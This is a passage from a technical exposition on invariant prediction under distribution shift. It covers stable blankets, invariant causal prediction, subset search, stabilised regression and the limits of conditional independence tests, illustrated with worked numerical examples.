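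Kühne and colleagues use a binary example to show why the second condition, about the graph, also matters. Y is a fair coin toss. Its child X_2 is 0 or 1, and the equation for X_2 can differ arbitrarily between domains. A second child, X_1, depends on both Y and X_2. It equals Y when X_2 is 0, and differs from Y with probability p < 1/2 when X_2 is 1. E acts on X_2 but not on X_1.

Since X_2 is a shifted child and X_1 is its descendant, both are forbidden. The stable blanket is empty, so it predicts a probability of 1/2 every time, with a squared error of 1/4. But X_1 is a good copy of Y in every domain. Suppose we predict X_1 itself when X_2 is 0, and when X_2 is 1 we predict 1 − p if X_1 is 1 and p if X_1 is 0. In the first case the error is zero. In the second, we miss by p with probability 1 − p and by 1 − p with probability p, so the mean squared error is

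(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

This holds whatever E does to X_2, because the copying errors are independent of both X_2 and Y. With p = 0.1, the error is at most 0.09 in every domain. P(Y | X_1, X_2) changes between domains, so {X_1, X_2} is not invariant. Still, a fixed predictor that uses both covariates is always far better than the best invariant one.

Kühne and colleagues generalise the example to regression. For every graph that violates the condition, there is a model in which some predictor does better than the stable blanket in every domain, even though strong interventions are possible. For every graph there is also a model in which the stable blanket is optimal, such as one where the parents determine Y exactly. So when a graph violates the condition, we cannot tell from the graph alone whether the stable blanket is optimal for a given model.

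### When it is better to use less of the stable information

The successful predictor in the binary example is a case of a general construction that Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed in 2019. It treats the shifted covariates as if somebody had set them from outside. It deletes every arrow into them, so their values no longer carry information about their causes, but it keeps their effects on other variables. The predictor is the mean of Y given X_S' and do(X_M), where M contains all the shifted covariates and S' is any set of unshifted ones. In the mouse example with X_2, it is again the average of X_1 and X_2, so it agrees with the stable blanket.

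In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) prove that taking S' to be all the unshifted covariates gives the smallest worst-case error if Y has no arrow to any unshifted child downstream of a shifted child. Kühne and colleagues use the same graphical condition. Under this condition, the predictor can be written without the do-operator, as an ordinary regression on the permitted covariates.

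If the condition fails, a smaller set can win. Liu and colleagues show this for the same graph as in the binary example, and Kühne and colleagues give a version with simple numbers. Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If X_2 is 0, then X_1 is a coin toss unrelated to Y. If X_2 is 1, then X_1 is 0 when Y is −1 and 1 otherwise. Treating X_2 as set from outside gives these predictions:

- 0 if X_2 is 0,
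- −1 if X_2 is 1 and X_1 is 0,
- 0.5 if X_2 is 1 and X_1 is 1.

In the source domain, X_2 is usually 1 when Y is −1 or 1 and usually 0 when Y is 0. The predictor has an error of 0.25 there, compared with 0.67 for always predicting 0. In a target domain where X_2 is 1 exactly when Y is 0, the predictor predicts 0.5 when Y is 0, and 0 when Y is −1 or 1. Its error is then (0.25 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.75, while always predicting 0 still has an error of 0.67. Choosing between the two by their source-domain error would therefore select the one with the higher worst-case error.

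Liu and colleagues explain why this does not contradict the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, in which the regression on an invariant subset beats any predictor that uses less information. The proof needs a distribution in which all the covariates outside S are noise while P(Y | X_S) stays the same. Here the prediction is not a conditional distribution that the domains share, and the equation for X_1 is fixed, so no domain can have the distribution that the proof needs. Domains can differ only in how X_2 responds to Y, and some responses make X_1 misleading.

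Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the worst-case error of each S' directly. They prove that in the worst domain the shifted covariates are always a deterministic function of their parents, so it is enough to search over such functions. In the example, the search finds the value of X_2 that gives the larger error for each value of Y. That value is 0 when Y is −1 or 1, and 1 when Y is 0, which matches the target domain above.

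The graph learned from data on Alzheimer's patients in seven age groups violates the condition. The set with the lowest estimated worst-case error had a maximum error of 0.89 across the unseen age groups, compared with 1.07 for the set that did best on validation data from the source domains. The gap is large, but it comes from three random splits of the age groups, and one age group has only 27 patients.

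### Many best candidates under latent confounding

With latent confounders, there may be no largest separating set. Kühne and colleagues construct an example in which Y has no parents and one child, X_1 = aY + noise. The domain variable acts only on X_2, and X_3 equals X_2 plus noise. One latent variable confounds X_1 and X_2, and another confounds Y and X_3. All noise terms have variance 1, and the two noise terms in each confounded pair have a correlation of 0.5.

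The path E → X_2 ↔ X_1 ← Y has colliders at X_2 and X_1, so conditioning on both opens it, but conditioning on either one alone does not. X_3 is usable only together with X_2, because conditioning on X_3 alone opens E → X_2 → X_3 ↔ Y. The maximal separating sets are therefore {X_1} and {X_2, X_3}. The error is 1/(1 + a²) with the first and 0.75 with the second. If a is 2, the first set is better, with an error of 0.20. If a is 0.5, its error is 0.80 and the second set is better, but the graph is the same in both cases, so we need data to choose between the sets.

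A predictor that is not a regression on an invariant subset can do better than either set. The difference X_3 − X_2 removes the shift, and a regression on X_1 and this difference has an error of 0.19 when a is 2 and 0.63 when a is 0.5. This predictor is safe because no domain changes the equation for X_3. In another of their examples, every source domain happens to shift two covariates by the same amount, so their difference looks equally stable. Predicting from that difference gives an error of 0.67, compared with 1 for the stable blanket. But the error rises to at least 1.22 in a target domain that replaces one of the two covariates with noise.

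Each additional choice of this kind multiplies the number of combinations. Kostin and colleagues report that d covariates can have as many as 2^(d/4) maximal separating sets, even if we know the whole graph and every place where the domains differ. For 40 covariates, that is 1,024 sets. Kühne and colleagues adapt a construction by Xiang to produce such candidates. On each path that the Markov blanket leaves open, they choose a suitable collider and remove it and its descendants. They then take the Markov blanket of Y in the remaining graph. Among subsets of the remaining covariates, this set predicts best in every domain. Sometimes one candidate contains all the others, as in the graph they propose for a light tunnel with several sensors. In general, though, different removals leave different covariates, and the best choice depends on the strength of the relations between them.

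## Searching for invariant subsets across labelled source domains

The stable blanket is easy to read off a causal graph, but the graph is usually unknown. With labelled data from several source domains, we can instead test subsets of covariates by checking whether the response depends on them in the same way in every domain. Invariant causal prediction by Peters and colleagues, the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and stabilised regression by Pfister and colleagues all do this, but they differ in how they use the subsets that pass the test.

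All three can show at most that a set is source-invariant, so anyone who uses their results for prediction relies on the untestable assumption that the invariance extends to the target domain.

### A search over three covariates

In the mouse example, X_1 is a cause of Y, and X_2 and X_3 are effects of Y. Suppose half of the source mice are untreated and the rest receive half a dose of the drug, which raises the mean of X_1 by 1 and adds 1.5 to X_3. The target mice receive the full dose, which doubles both shifts. The drug does not act on X_2 or Y.

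For each of the eight subsets, we fit one linear regression to the pooled source data and compare the average residual (the response minus the prediction) in the two source domains. With no covariates, for example, we predict the pooled mean of 0.5 for every mouse. The mean response is 0 in the untreated mice and 1 in the treated ones, so the average residuals are −0.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1. An invariant subset has no gap. With unlimited data, the results are:

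| Covariates | Gap between average residuals | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| X_1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X_2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| X_3 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.48 |
| X_1 and X_2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X_1 and X_3 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| X_2 and X_3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| all three | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Only {X_1} and {X_1, X_2} pass. Invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, {X_1}. The subset search returns {X_1, X_2}, which has the lower source error. Stabilised regression also uses only {X_1, X_2}, because {X_1} predicts much worse. With finite data the tests make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake depends on the algorithm.

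### Invariant causal prediction

The inputs are labelled data from at least two domains, a level α such as 0.05, and a test that rejects a source-invariant set with probability at most α. The procedure has three steps:

1. Test every subset of the covariates, including the empty set.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the covariates that belong to all of the kept sets.

The output is a list of covariates that the user can take to be causes of Y. For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits a regression to all but one domain and checks whether its errors in the remaining domain are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster but approximate, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals across domains.

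The guarantee follows from a short argument. If the domain variable E does not act on Y and there are no latent confounders, the set of causal parents is source-invariant, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. Every covariate in the output belongs to every kept set. Whenever the test keeps the parents, the output therefore contains nothing but parents:

P(output ⊆ parents) ≥ P(the test keeps the parents) ≥ 1 − α.

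With ten covariates the procedure runs 1,024 tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because the proof relies only on the test of the true parent set. It does not need faithfulness either. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the output, and wrongly rejecting one may enlarge it, but not beyond the parents.

The procedure also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each kept set, we compute the usual intervals from the pooled data, and we take the union over all kept sets. This union covers the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α, since the test may wrongly reject the set of parents and the intervals for the parents may miss the true coefficients, each with probability α.

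The drawback of this safety is that the procedure often finds few causes. A covariate appears in the output only if the test rejects every set that omits it, and with ten covariates there are 512 such sets. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) note in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* that the procedure can have limited power at moderate sample sizes, and that its tests on residuals can miss changes in the regression coefficients. They distinguish recovering all the parents, which requires domains that differ enough, from finding some of the parents with a controlled error rate, without requiring such differences. Invariant causal prediction is designed for the second goal.

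For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure can identify all the parents of Y if a separate experiment on each covariate fixes it at a value other than its usual mean. Intervening on a single parent is also enough if that parent is a direct effect of all the other parents, except when the coefficients take coincidental values.

Users can also choose how to define the domains. Merging two domains gives each test more data but may hide a difference that would have ruled out a set. Users can also split a single dataset into artificial domains by the value of a variable, provided that this variable is neither Y nor an effect of Y. A variable recorded before Y is a safe choice. The guarantee still holds after such a split because Y is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

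### Empty output and rejection of every set

Invariant causal prediction can fail to name any cause for two very different reasons.

First, the kept sets may have no covariate in common. This may happen just because the domains are too similar or the samples too small, so it is not evidence that Y has no causes among the covariates. In the example, a small sample may not reveal the gap of 0.31 for {X_2}. The test then keeps {X_1}, {X_2} and {X_1, X_2}, and their intersection is empty.

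More data does not always help. If the graph is E → A → X_1 → Y, the sets {A} and {X_1} are both invariant, and their intersection is empty however many mice we measure. Peters and colleagues give an example with exact cancellation, in which Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, and A has the same distribution as the noise in B. One experiment sets A to 0 and another sets B to 0. The experiments intervene on both parents of Y, but Y has the same distribution in every domain, so the empty set is invariant.

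The second reason is that the test rejects every set, including the empty one. Step 3, taken literally, would then return all the covariates, since no kept set omits any of them, so software has to handle this case separately. If the assumptions hold, this happens with probability at most α, because the test would have to reject the set of Y's parents. Rejection of every set is therefore evidence against the assumptions. The domains may act on Y directly, a latent variable may confound Y with one of its causes, or the relation may be nonlinear when the test assumes linearity. Peters and colleagues argue that a direct effect of the domain on Y usually reduces the procedure's power and does not usually lead to false discoveries.

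If the accepted sets have an empty intersection, they are still source-invariant candidates for prediction, but if the test rejects every set, there are no candidates. Meinshausen's *Package {InvariantCausalPrediction}*, the manual for an R implementation, lists the largest p-value across all tested sets as a separate output, along with a goodness-of-fit cutoff, so users can check whether any set fits. The software can also stop as soon as the intersection is empty, which saves time when the aim is to find causes, but someone who wants to predict needs the results for the remaining sets.

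### From finding causes to predicting

The intersection suits causal discovery because it excludes any covariate that is in doubt. For prediction, excluding such covariates discards useful information. In the example, the intersection leaves out X_2, although including it would halve the target error.

The output may not be invariant. In the graph E → A → X_1 → Y, the procedure rejects the empty set because the distribution of Y differs between domains, but still returns it because the accepted sets {A} and {X_1} have no variable in common. Using the empty set as the set of predictors would give the same predicted mean in every domain, while a regression on either A or X_1 would be correct in every domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose one set instead of taking the intersection.

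Their subset search takes labelled data from the source domains and a threshold δ, usually 0.05:

1. For each subset, fit a linear regression to part of the pooled source data, and compute its residuals on the rest, the validation data.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every source domain.
3. Among the subsets with a p-value above δ, return the one with the lowest error on the validation data.

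For step 2, they propose a kernel test of whether the residuals are independent of the domain or, for Gaussian data, Levene's test, which compares only the variances. They justify Levene's test by saying that the residuals average zero in every domain if the regression has an intercept. This is true of the pooled data but not of each domain, as the gaps in the table show. The drug shifts only the means, so for each of the eight subsets in the example, the residual variance is the same in both domains. With Levene's test, the search would keep all eight subsets and return all three covariates.

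The threshold determines how much the search behaves like ordinary regression. With δ = 0, every subset passes, and the search returns all the covariates or whichever subset has the lowest validation error. If δ is so high that no subset passes, the version in their experiments still returns the subset with the largest p-value, so users have to check for themselves whether any subset passed.

The search has no counterpart to the 1 − α guarantee. If the selected set is also invariant in the target domain, the worst-case theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applies, but nothing limits the probability of selecting a set that isn't. Wrongly kept sets are also more harmful here than in invariant causal prediction. Unstable covariates are often good predictors in the source domains, so a wrongly kept set is likely to have the lowest source error. If the test fails to detect the gap for {X_2,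 X_3}, the search selects that set over {X_1, X_2}, and the target error is 0.81 instead of 0.50. After the same mistake, invariant causal prediction would return the empty set.

For more cautious users, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting the predictions of all the kept sets instead of choosing one. With probability at least 1 − α, one of these predictions comes from the set that is also invariant in the target domain. If the predictions are close, the choice of set makes little difference to the prediction.

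A greedy version of the search is available for problems with many covariates. It starts from the sets with a single covariate and adds or removes one covariate at a time. If any of the neighbouring sets pass the test, it moves to the one with the lowest error, and otherwise to the one that comes closest to passing. With ten covariates it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.57 seconds for the full search, but it is not guaranteed to find the best set.

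### Adding data from the target domain

If some target points have labels, we can still use the unstable covariates. In the mouse example, we can estimate how Y depends on X_1 from the source data, and how X_3 depends on Y under the full dose from a few labelled target mice. Bayes' rule combines the two into the ideal target regression on X_1 and X_3, which has an error of 0.20.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues implement this idea as a missing-data problem. For a given invariant set S, they delete all other covariates from the source data, keep the labelled target points complete, and pool the two. They then fit a joint Gaussian distribution with the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in the missing values from the current estimate and re-estimating the distribution. They compute the regression of Y on all the covariates from the fitted covariances. They can also add unlabelled target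 points to the pool, with Y missing. They run this procedure for every set that passed the invariance test and choose the one with the lowest cross-validation error on the labelled target points.

A more obvious method is to estimate the covariances in the target domain and overwrite some of them with values implied by the source regression. This often did worse than ignoring the source data, because the result is often not a valid covariance matrix. The EM version avoids this problem, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give no guarantee for its predictions.

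### How well the subset search worked

In the main simulation of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the response had three causes, and three other covariates depended on it in ways that varied between domains. Each source domain had 4,000 data points. Both the full and the greedy search predicted better in new domains than a regression on all covariates. With more than five source domains, the full search did as well as a regression on the true causes. With 30 covariates, only the greedy search was feasible, and it did better than the alternatives.

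In another simulation, only some of the non-causal covariates shifted between source domains. The search usually excluded the ones that shifted and kept the rest, because it can exclude only covariates that are visibly unstable across the source domains.

The gains from labelled target data were less clear. With six domains of 900 points each and the true causes known, the EM method beat a regression fitted only to the target data in most of 100 runs and was only slightly worse in the rest. But in a comparison with 50 to 1,000 points per domain, the differences in error between the best methods were not statistically significant.

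Their test on real data uses the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 samples that each have one gene deleted. The unmodified samples form one source domain and the deletion samples form the other. The task is to predict the activity of one gene from that of ten others, which the Lasso (a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero) selects beforehand. For each test, they held out the single sample in which one of these ten genes was deleted, ran the search on the rest, and predicted the response in the held-out sample.

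In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the response. It remained a good predictor after the deletion, and ordinary regression on all ten genes worked well. In another 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the response but did not cause it. Ordinary regression did badly on these, and predicting the mean did comparatively well. The subset search gave reasonable predictions in both groups, without using information about which group a problem belonged to. In the 269 non-causal problems, it was also less prone to severe mistakes than ordinary regression. For any chosen factor, ordinary regression's squared error exceeded the search's by that factor on more genes than the reverse.

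This is encouraging, because holding out the sample left no source data in which the tested gene was deleted, so the search could identify the gene as unstable only from the effects of other deletions. However, each test uses a single sample, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues chose the 269 problems to be hard for ordinary regression. On a dataset about schools, the search did no better or worse than pooling, and they suspect this is because the schools do not differ much.

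### Stabilised regression

The subset search stakes everything on one set, although several may be almost equally good and the tests cannot reliably tell which of them are invariant. Pfister and colleagues average over the good candidates instead. Their inputs are labelled source data, any regression method, and one cutoff each for invariance and prediction:

1. Fit a regression to the pooled source data for every subset, or for a random selection of subsets if there are too many.
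2. Keep the subsets that pass a test of invariance across the source domains.
3. Among these, find the subset with the lowest error, and discard every subset that predicts clearly worse.
4. Average the predictions of the remaining subsets, with equal weights.

Step 3 repeatedly resamples the data and recomputes the error of the best subset each time. With a cutoff of 1%, a subset is kept if its error is no larger than the 99th percentile of these recomputed errors. This keeps the subsets whose extra error over the best subset could be due to chance.

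Suppose again that the test wrongly keeps {X_2, X_3}, and that both this set and {X_1, X_2} survive step 3. In the target domain, the regression on {X_2, X_3} predicts 0.75 too high on average. The regression on {X_1, X_2} is right on average, so the mean of the two predictions is 0.375 too high, and the bias contributes 0.14 to the squared error instead of 0.56. The random errors also partly cancel. The mean prediction has a target error of 0.46, compared with 0.81 for {X_2, X_3} alone. Averaging also helps when the test wrongly rejects the best set, as long as similar sets survive.

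Whether step 3 keeps {X_1, X_2} depends on the sample size, because its source error is 0.50 and that of the wrongly kept set, {X_2, X_3}, is 0.31. With about two dozen mice, this difference is roughly the largest the filter allows, and a test at the 1% level fails to detect the gap for {X_2, X_3} more than half the time. With 200 mice, the filter would discard {X_1, X_2} if {X_2, X_3} were still a candidate, but the test would almost certainly have rejected {X_2, X_3} by then.

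The protection fails if the source domains shift X_3 only slightly. The instability is then hard to detect, but X_3 still greatly improves the source predictions. Every surviving set contains X_3, so all the averaged predictions have errors in the same direction.

Pfister and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated linear datasets with ten covariates, five source domains and 250 data points per domain. The source shifts ranged from −1 to 1 and the target shifts from −10 to 10. In 542 datasets no child of Y was shifted, and nearly all methods predicted about equally well. In the other 458, only stabilised regression and instrumental-variable regression, which also guards against arbitrarily large shifts, were expected to generalise, and stabilised regression had the lower error. Its advantage was larger in a second simulation with 1,000 covariates and 100 points per domain, where it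 first narrowed the covariates to ten. Pfister and colleagues credit the averaging for this advantage, but they did not compare stabilised regression with the subset search, so the simulations do not show how much averaging improves on choosing the single best set.

The main application was a search for related genes, using 315 measurements of 3,939 proteins from mice on a low-fat or a high-fat diet, with diet as the domain variable. When the response was a gene known to help make cholesterol, many of the genes the method selected belonged to the same biological pathway or an adjacent one. Across seven pathways, the method usually recovered known members at least as well as other methods, although simple correlations often did very well on the protein data.

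### Extension to classification

Kühne and colleagues adapted the method to yes-or-no responses in 2026. Their *stabilised classification* fits classifiers instead of regressions, scores their predictions by log loss instead of squared error, and uses invariance tests suited to a binary response. The filters and the averaging are unchanged.

They tested it on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with an adjustable coloured light source and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The response was a binary version of one infrared reading, and the training data came from three domains. In the target domain, an opponent could choose among up to 49 interventions on the two sensors at the third position to lower the average prediction.

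Only one subset, the colour settings and the two sensors at the second position, passed both filters. It is also the stable blanket in the graph that Kühne and colleagues consider plausible for the device, although the algorithm did not use the graph. Once the opponent could choose from at least a tenth of the interventions, no other predictor had a lower error, and for large interventions the classifier using all the variables did worst. The result supports only the filters, because with one subset there was nothing to average.

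## Conditional independence tests and their errors

For every subset S, each of these searches tests the null hypothesis that P(Y | X_S) is the same in all source domains, or equivalently that Y is independent of E given X_S. The test computes a p-value from the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05. The search keeps S as source-invariant unless the test rejects the null hypothesis.

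The test makes a *false rejection* when it discards a source-invariant set, and a *false acceptance* when it keeps a set that is not source-invariant. The *power* of a test is its probability of rejecting a set that is not source-invariant. All the tests below need values of Y from every domain they compare, so they cannot check invariance in an unlabeled target domain.

### Tests that assume a linear model

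If Y is linear in the covariates and its noise is normal with constant variance, S is source-invariant exactly when the regression coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every source domain. Peters and colleagues propose two tests for this. One is the Chow test, which predicts each domain from the others. The other is faster and works on the pooled residuals, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances, then doubling the smaller p-value.

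The faster test can miss a change of slope. Suppose X_1 has mean 0 and variance 1 in both source domains, and Y is 1.5X_1 plus noise of variance 1 in the first domain and 0.5X_1 plus the same noise in the second. The pooled regression has a slope of 1, and its residuals have mean 0 and variance 1.25 in both domains. The Chow test would detect the change with enough data, because the line fitted to one domain has an error variance of 2 in the other.

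A *partial correlation* test correlates the residuals of two linear regressions, one of Y on X_S and one of E on X_S. If all the variables are jointly normal, this correlation is zero exactly when Y and E are independent given X_S, but a domain label is not normal. With two domains, the test is equivalent to adding E to the regression of Y on X_S and checking whether its coefficient is zero, so it can detect a shift in the intercept but not the change of slope above. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, add that common versions of the test have the wrong false rejection rate when the spread of both variables depends on the covariates.

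Linear tests can also reject the right set and keep a wrong one. In an example that Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) give in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, the domain acts only on X_1, and

Y = X_1 + 0.5X_1² + N_Y, X_2 = 0.5X_1² − X_1 + Y + N_2,

where N_Y and N_2 are normal with equal variances. The only parent of Y is X_1, but the best straight line through a curve depends on where the points lie, so the linear test rejects {X_1}. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X_2 = X_1² + N_Y + N_2, and therefore

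Y = X_1 + 0.5X_2 + 0.5(N_Y − N_2).

This relation is linear, and its noise is independent of both covariates and of the domain. The test therefore accepts only {X_1, X_2}, so invariant causal prediction would report X_2 as a cause of Y when it is an effect. The example needs finely tuned functions, but the false rejection of {X_1} occurs with almost any nonlinear function.

### Flexible regressions and kernels

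Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six nonlinear tests. The most robust in their simulations fits a flexible regression to the pooled data and then tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every domain. It assumes additive noise. In the earlier example with Y = X_1 N_Y, the residual variance is 1 in one domain and 5 in the other, so the test would reject {X_1} even though P(Y | X_1) is invariant. It would also, again, fail to detect the change of slope.

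Another of the six predicts Y twice, once from X_S and once from X_S and the domain label, and checks whether the label improves the predictions. In the slope example, adding the label would lower the error from 1.25 to 1. A third test reverses the roles and checks whether Y helps to predict the domain. Heinze-Deml and colleagues found it hard to achieve high power with any of the six when Y had more than two parents.

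*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains kernel tests through an exact criterion. Take a function f of Y and a function g of E, and subtract from each its conditional mean given X_S. Multiply the two residuals and a weight w(X_S) together, and average the product. Y and E are independent given X_S exactly when this average is zero for every f, g and w. A kernel test combines the averages for a very large family of smooth functions into a single statistic. In principle it can therefore detect any dependence between Y and E that remains given X_S, but it has to estimate many conditional means at once.

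### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters proposed a much simpler statistic, which uses only one choice of f, g and w. For two domains labelled 0 and 1, regress Y on X_S by any method to get predictions m(x), and regress E on X_S to get p(x), the estimated probability that a point with covariates x comes from domain 1. For each data point i, compute

R_i = (y_i − m(x_i)) (e_i − p(x_i)).

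The *generalised covariance measure* is

T = √n × (mean of the R_i) / (standard deviation of the R_i).

Under the null hypothesis, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the test rejects at the 5% level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With more domains, the test uses one label per domain and compares the largest absolute value with a higher threshold.

The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Each error can shrink quite slowly, at a rate many regression methods achieve. Shah and Peters regard this as the method's advantage, because analysts know more about choosing a good regression than about guessing the form of a joint distribution.

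To see what the test can miss, let μ_0(x) and μ_1(x) be the mean responses in the two domains at x. With perfect regressions, the average of R_i is the average over all x of

p(x)(1 − p(x)) (μ_1(x) − μ_0(x)).

This measure is zero if the domains differ only in the variance or shape of the noise. It is also zero if the difference in means is positive for some x and negative for others and these cancel, as in the slope example. Only the second case harms point predictions. If X_1 has a mean of 2 in the target domain and the slope there is 0.5, the pooled line predicts 1 too high on average. A weighted version of the measure uses a weight w(x) chosen to prevent this cancellation.

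Conditional independence tests differ in whether they check the conditional mean or the whole conditional distribution. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give the example of Y = 2X + noise in two domains, where the noise has the same mean and variance but a different shape. A test of coefficients and residual variances accepts {X}, although P(Y | X) is not invariant. A kernel test would reject {X} with enough data, unless its kernel for Y is linear. Patel notes that with a linear kernel the test compares only means. Rejecting {X} would be correct for prediction intervals but would discard a good set for point predictions.

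### Why no test works for every distribution

Every test described so far assumes something about how Y depends on the covariates. Shah and Peters proved that this is unavoidable when the covariates are continuous. Suppose a test's false rejection rate is at most α for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. Then, at any sample size, its power is at most α against every continuous alternative, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

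The proof encodes Y in the distant decimal places of X_1. It starts with any distribution in which P(Y | X_1) differs between domains, rounds Y to a few digits, and writes those digits into X_1 from its thirtieth decimal place onwards. No ordinary measurement or test would detect the change. X_1 now contains the value of Y, apart from some rounding noise that does not depend on the domain, so Y is independent of the domain given X_1. A test that usually rejects the null hypothesis under the original distribution will also usually reject it under the altered one, where it is true. Some tests might be sensitive to the thirtieth digit, so the full proof considers many places to put the digits of Y and shows that no test can avoid this error for all of them.

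The theorem also holds when one of the two variables is a discrete label such as E. The proof assumes the label is random, but the number of points from each domain is often fixed in advance. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same result for fixed numbers. The theorem doesn't apply to discrete covariates, because we can split the data by covariate value and run an ordinary independence test within each group. This works for sex and blood group, but ten yes-or-no covariates already make 1,024 groups.

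With continuous covariates, a useful test has to restrict the null hypothesis. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual restrictions: a parametric model, a known or well-estimated distribution of one variable given the covariates, a constraint on the shape of the distributions, or conditional distributions that change smoothly with the covariates. Smoothness rules out cases where a covariate's thirtieth decimal place carries information, which few people would expect of a blood measurement.

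Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. For each distribution satisfying the null hypothesis, the false rejection rate eventually falls to α, but the guarantee doesn't specify how much data this takes. The t-test for a zero mean has the same weak guarantee, yet with enough data it detects any nonzero mean. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) settled an open question by proving that no test of conditional independence can do the same. For every such test, there are dependent distributions against which its power stays arbitrarily close to α, however much data we collect. The weaker guarantee still allows better tests than the stricter one, because Sutherland also constructs a test whose limiting power is above α against every alternative and reaches 1 when the dependence exceeds a chosen threshold.

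### How the difficulty appears in practice

He et al. argue that popular tests fail so often on ordinary data because of errors in the regressions, not because dependence is hidden in a variable's digits. If the true conditional means were known, a kernel test could have a guaranteed false rejection rate and still detect every alternative with enough data. When the means are estimated, both regressions may be wrong in the same region of covariate space, and their errors then look like dependence between Y and E.

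Adding test data can make this worse. If the regressions don't improve as the test sample grows, the spurious dependence stays the same size while the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the test eventually rejects a true null hypothesis almost every time.

Kernel tests also require a choice of the scale at which to measure dependence. If the scale is too coarse, positive and negative dependence cancel, and if it is too fine, there are too few points to compare. He et al. chose the scale that maximised estimated power. This helped detect real dependence, but with only 200 points for training the regressions, the scales with the highest estimated power were often those at which the regression errors stood out, and false rejections rose sharply. With 1,000 training points, false rejections stayed under control. In another simulation with several covariates, the false rejection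 rate was 0.21 when the same covariate governed both the means and the dependence, and 0.10 when different covariates governed them.

### Missed shifts and lost subsets

Suppose for some subset S the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the intercept differs by 0.2 between two source domains. Suppose also that the covariates in S have the same distribution in both domains, so that the whole shift appears in the mean residuals. With 50 points per domain, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 0.2, as large as the shift. A t-test at the 5% level then has about a 17% chance of detecting the shift. With 500 points per domain, the standard error is 0.063 and the power is about 88%. Reaching 80% power takes about 390 points per domain, and a shift half as large would take four times as many.

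With 50 points per domain, the search keeps this subset about five times out of six. But the shift in the target domain can be much larger than 0.2. If the intercept shifts by 3 there, the mean squared error rises from about 1 to about 10.

A false rejection usually increases prediction error less than a false acceptance does. If the test wrongly rejects {X_1, X_2} in the mouse example, the search uses {X_1} instead, and the error doubles from 0.5 to 1. The level of the test limits only false rejections. This suits invariant causal prediction, whose guarantee depends on not rejecting the parents, but prediction usually needs more protection against false acceptances.

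Raising the level of the test to 20% increases its power with 50 points per domain from 17% to 40%, but the test then discards one in five invariant subsets. It also helps to report a confidence interval for the shift. With 50 points per domain, an estimated shift of exactly zero has a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.39, so non-rejection is weak evidence of invariance. With 500 points, the interval is −0.12 to 0.12.

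### Testing many domains and many subsets

Peters and colleagues compare each domain with all the others, so checking a single subset requires one test per domain. To keep the subset's overall false rejection rate at most α, they divide α by the number of domains (a Bonferroni correction). With five domains and α = 0.05, each test has a level of 0.01.

Correcting for the number of subsets as well would be a mistake in a search for predictors. Ten covariates have 1,024 subsets, and dividing the 0.05 level by 1,024 would cut the power in the 500-point example from 88% to 18%. The correction prevents false rejections by accepting more sets that are not invariant. Even without the correction, if 900 of the subsets are not invariant and the test detects each with probability 95%, the test wrongly keeps 45 of them on average. The search then selects the kept set with the lowest source error.

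Patel's simulations show how often the test errs at different sample sizes. In one, a preliminary step reduced 1,000 covariates to ten, which have 210 subsets of size four. Y had four parents, so at most one of these subsets could be invariant under the conditions of Patel's theorem. The test accepted an average of 25 subsets at a sample size of 500 and four at 2,000. In a smaller simulation with three parents, the test accepted the set of parents and rejected every smaller set in three of eight models at a sample size of 500, six at 1,000 and seven at 2,000.

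### Domains that do not overlap

To compare P(Y | X_S) between domains, we need points with similar covariates from each. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one domain and between 2 and 3 in another, and Y is X² plus noise in both. The best straight lines have slopes of 1 and 5, so a linear test rejects {X} although it is invariant. A test that uses flexible regression can make the opposite error. Even if the domains follow different relations, a single curve can fit both because the ranges of X don't overlap, so the test accepts {X}.

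The generalised covariance measure cannot detect dependence on the domain here. Each x occurs in only one domain, so p(x)(1 − p(x)) is zero everywhere and only regression error remains. Lee and colleagues describe a test that reweights the points of one domain until its covariates match those of the other, then compares the joint distributions of X and Y. This also requires overlap, and they assume that the covariates have the same support in both domains. Strong interventions make unstable sets easier to distinguish from invariant ones, but they also separate the domains, which makes the tests less reliable.

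### Patel's calibration study

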